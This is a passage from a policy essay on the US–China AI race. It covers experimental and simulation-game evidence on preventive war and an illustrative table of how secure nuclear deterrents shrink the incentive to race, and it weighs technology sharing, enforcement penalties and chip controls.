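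The same economists studied a different motive for war in *Preventive Wars* (2022). A rising player offered a declining player a share of a prize in each of two rounds, and the declining player could accept or fight. Between the rounds, the rising player became more likely to win a fight. Wars were less common when this shift was smaller, when the rising player could commit to a later offer, and when the players could message each other. But the differences were smaller than theory predicted, because some people fought where it predicted peace and others kept the peace where it predicted certain war. Very costly wars almost disappeared if the rising player was generous enough in the first round.

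It is hard to know how much of this applies to governments. The players risked a few dollars and mostly decided alone, whereas governments have advisers, domestic rivals and years to think. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) found that in one group version of the button game, the possibility of being attacked made people more afraid but did not change how often they struck. In groups with leaders or ways to punish members, both of which real states have, people under threat did tend to strike first.

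Simulation games put players in more realistic roles but provide weaker evidence of cause and effect. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, run over four years, in which participants play governments and AI companies. The facilitators saw races destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. The paper reports what experienced facilitators noticed, without a comparison group. The game also assumes that transformative AI will arrive, so players have no good reason to doubt that AI will be powerful.

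None of these experiments changed one player's belief about the prize while leaving the other's unchanged. In a direct test, experimenters could tell one player that second place was safe and the other that it was ruinous, and vary whether each knew what the other had been told.

### What would make doubt well founded

If only an expert's reassurance makes a government doubt that the first mover would gain a decisive advantage, the government may change its mind when the next impressive model appears. Its doubt would be more likely to last if it could see why a rival's breakthrough would not be fatal. The most important reason would be a nuclear force of its own that could survive whatever the rival invented.

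One country's secure deterrent reduces the prize gap (the difference in value between first and second place) for both countries. If China's forces are safe, China has less to fear from coming second, and the United States has less to gain from coming first because it could not disarm China. In the illustrative table below, each country initially values first place at 100 and second place at 20. Securing a country's deterrent raises the value it places on coming second by 25 and lowers the value its rival places on coming first by 15.

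| Whose deterrent is secure | American prize gap | Chinese prize gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 |
| China's only | 65 | 55 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

Racing is the dominant strategy when the gap exceeds 50, so restraint is possible here only with two secure deterrents. Even then, each country must be 80 per cent confident that the other will be cautious. If economic changes raised the value of second place by another 20, the required confidence would fall to 40 per cent.

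Countries can use decoys and Fearon's other methods to make their own forces safer without a treaty, which is especially useful when they don't trust each other. The rocket game gives some support for hiding forces, since players attacked less when they couldn't see what they faced. But each side would have to accept the other's forces becoming safer too. American strategists who want to be able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons would see a safer Chinese arsenal as a loss, even though it would give China less reason to race.

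Command systems may need attention sooner than submarines. A new submarine takes years to build, while a country with a lead in AI could use it for cyberattacks almost immediately. Leaders need to know that they could still give orders after an attack, so that they can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Isolated networks, spare communication links and protected command posts give them more time to decide. Automatic retaliation and orders to fire on warning would reduce that time.

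Improving second place in other ways is harder. Mueller includes agreements to share technology among the ways to reassure a nervous rival, but a country that promises to share AI after winning may no longer need to keep its word once it has won. Sharing would be more convincing if it started earlier. The two countries could jointly own some data centres, or give each other's hospitals and laboratories access to their best models. Under either arrangement, the country in second place would already have a share of the technology when the other country won.

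Another possibility is to make first place less rewarding for a country that cheats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which shows whether a country is keeping an agreement, from enforcement, which penalizes a country for breaking it. In the example with a gap of 80, a country facing a cautious rival gains 6 more by racing than by being cautious too, so a penalty larger than 6 would remove the temptation. They suggest severe economic sanctions but acknowledge that concrete proposals are scarce. Other countries would have to impose the penalty early, while the cheater still depended on their trade.

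Some of these measures conflict with others. Letting a rival copy advanced AI quickly makes second place safer, but it also puts dangerous systems in more hands, the threat that worries Fearon most. Sharing medical discoveries or supervised access to a model would carry less of this risk than sharing the model itself.

Washington's chip controls work against any relaxation of the competition. They may slow a Chinese programme that Americans fear and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but they also make China more likely to finish second and make second place worse for it. A Chinese official who is told that AI offers no decisive advantage could reasonably ask why the United States is working so hard to hold China back.
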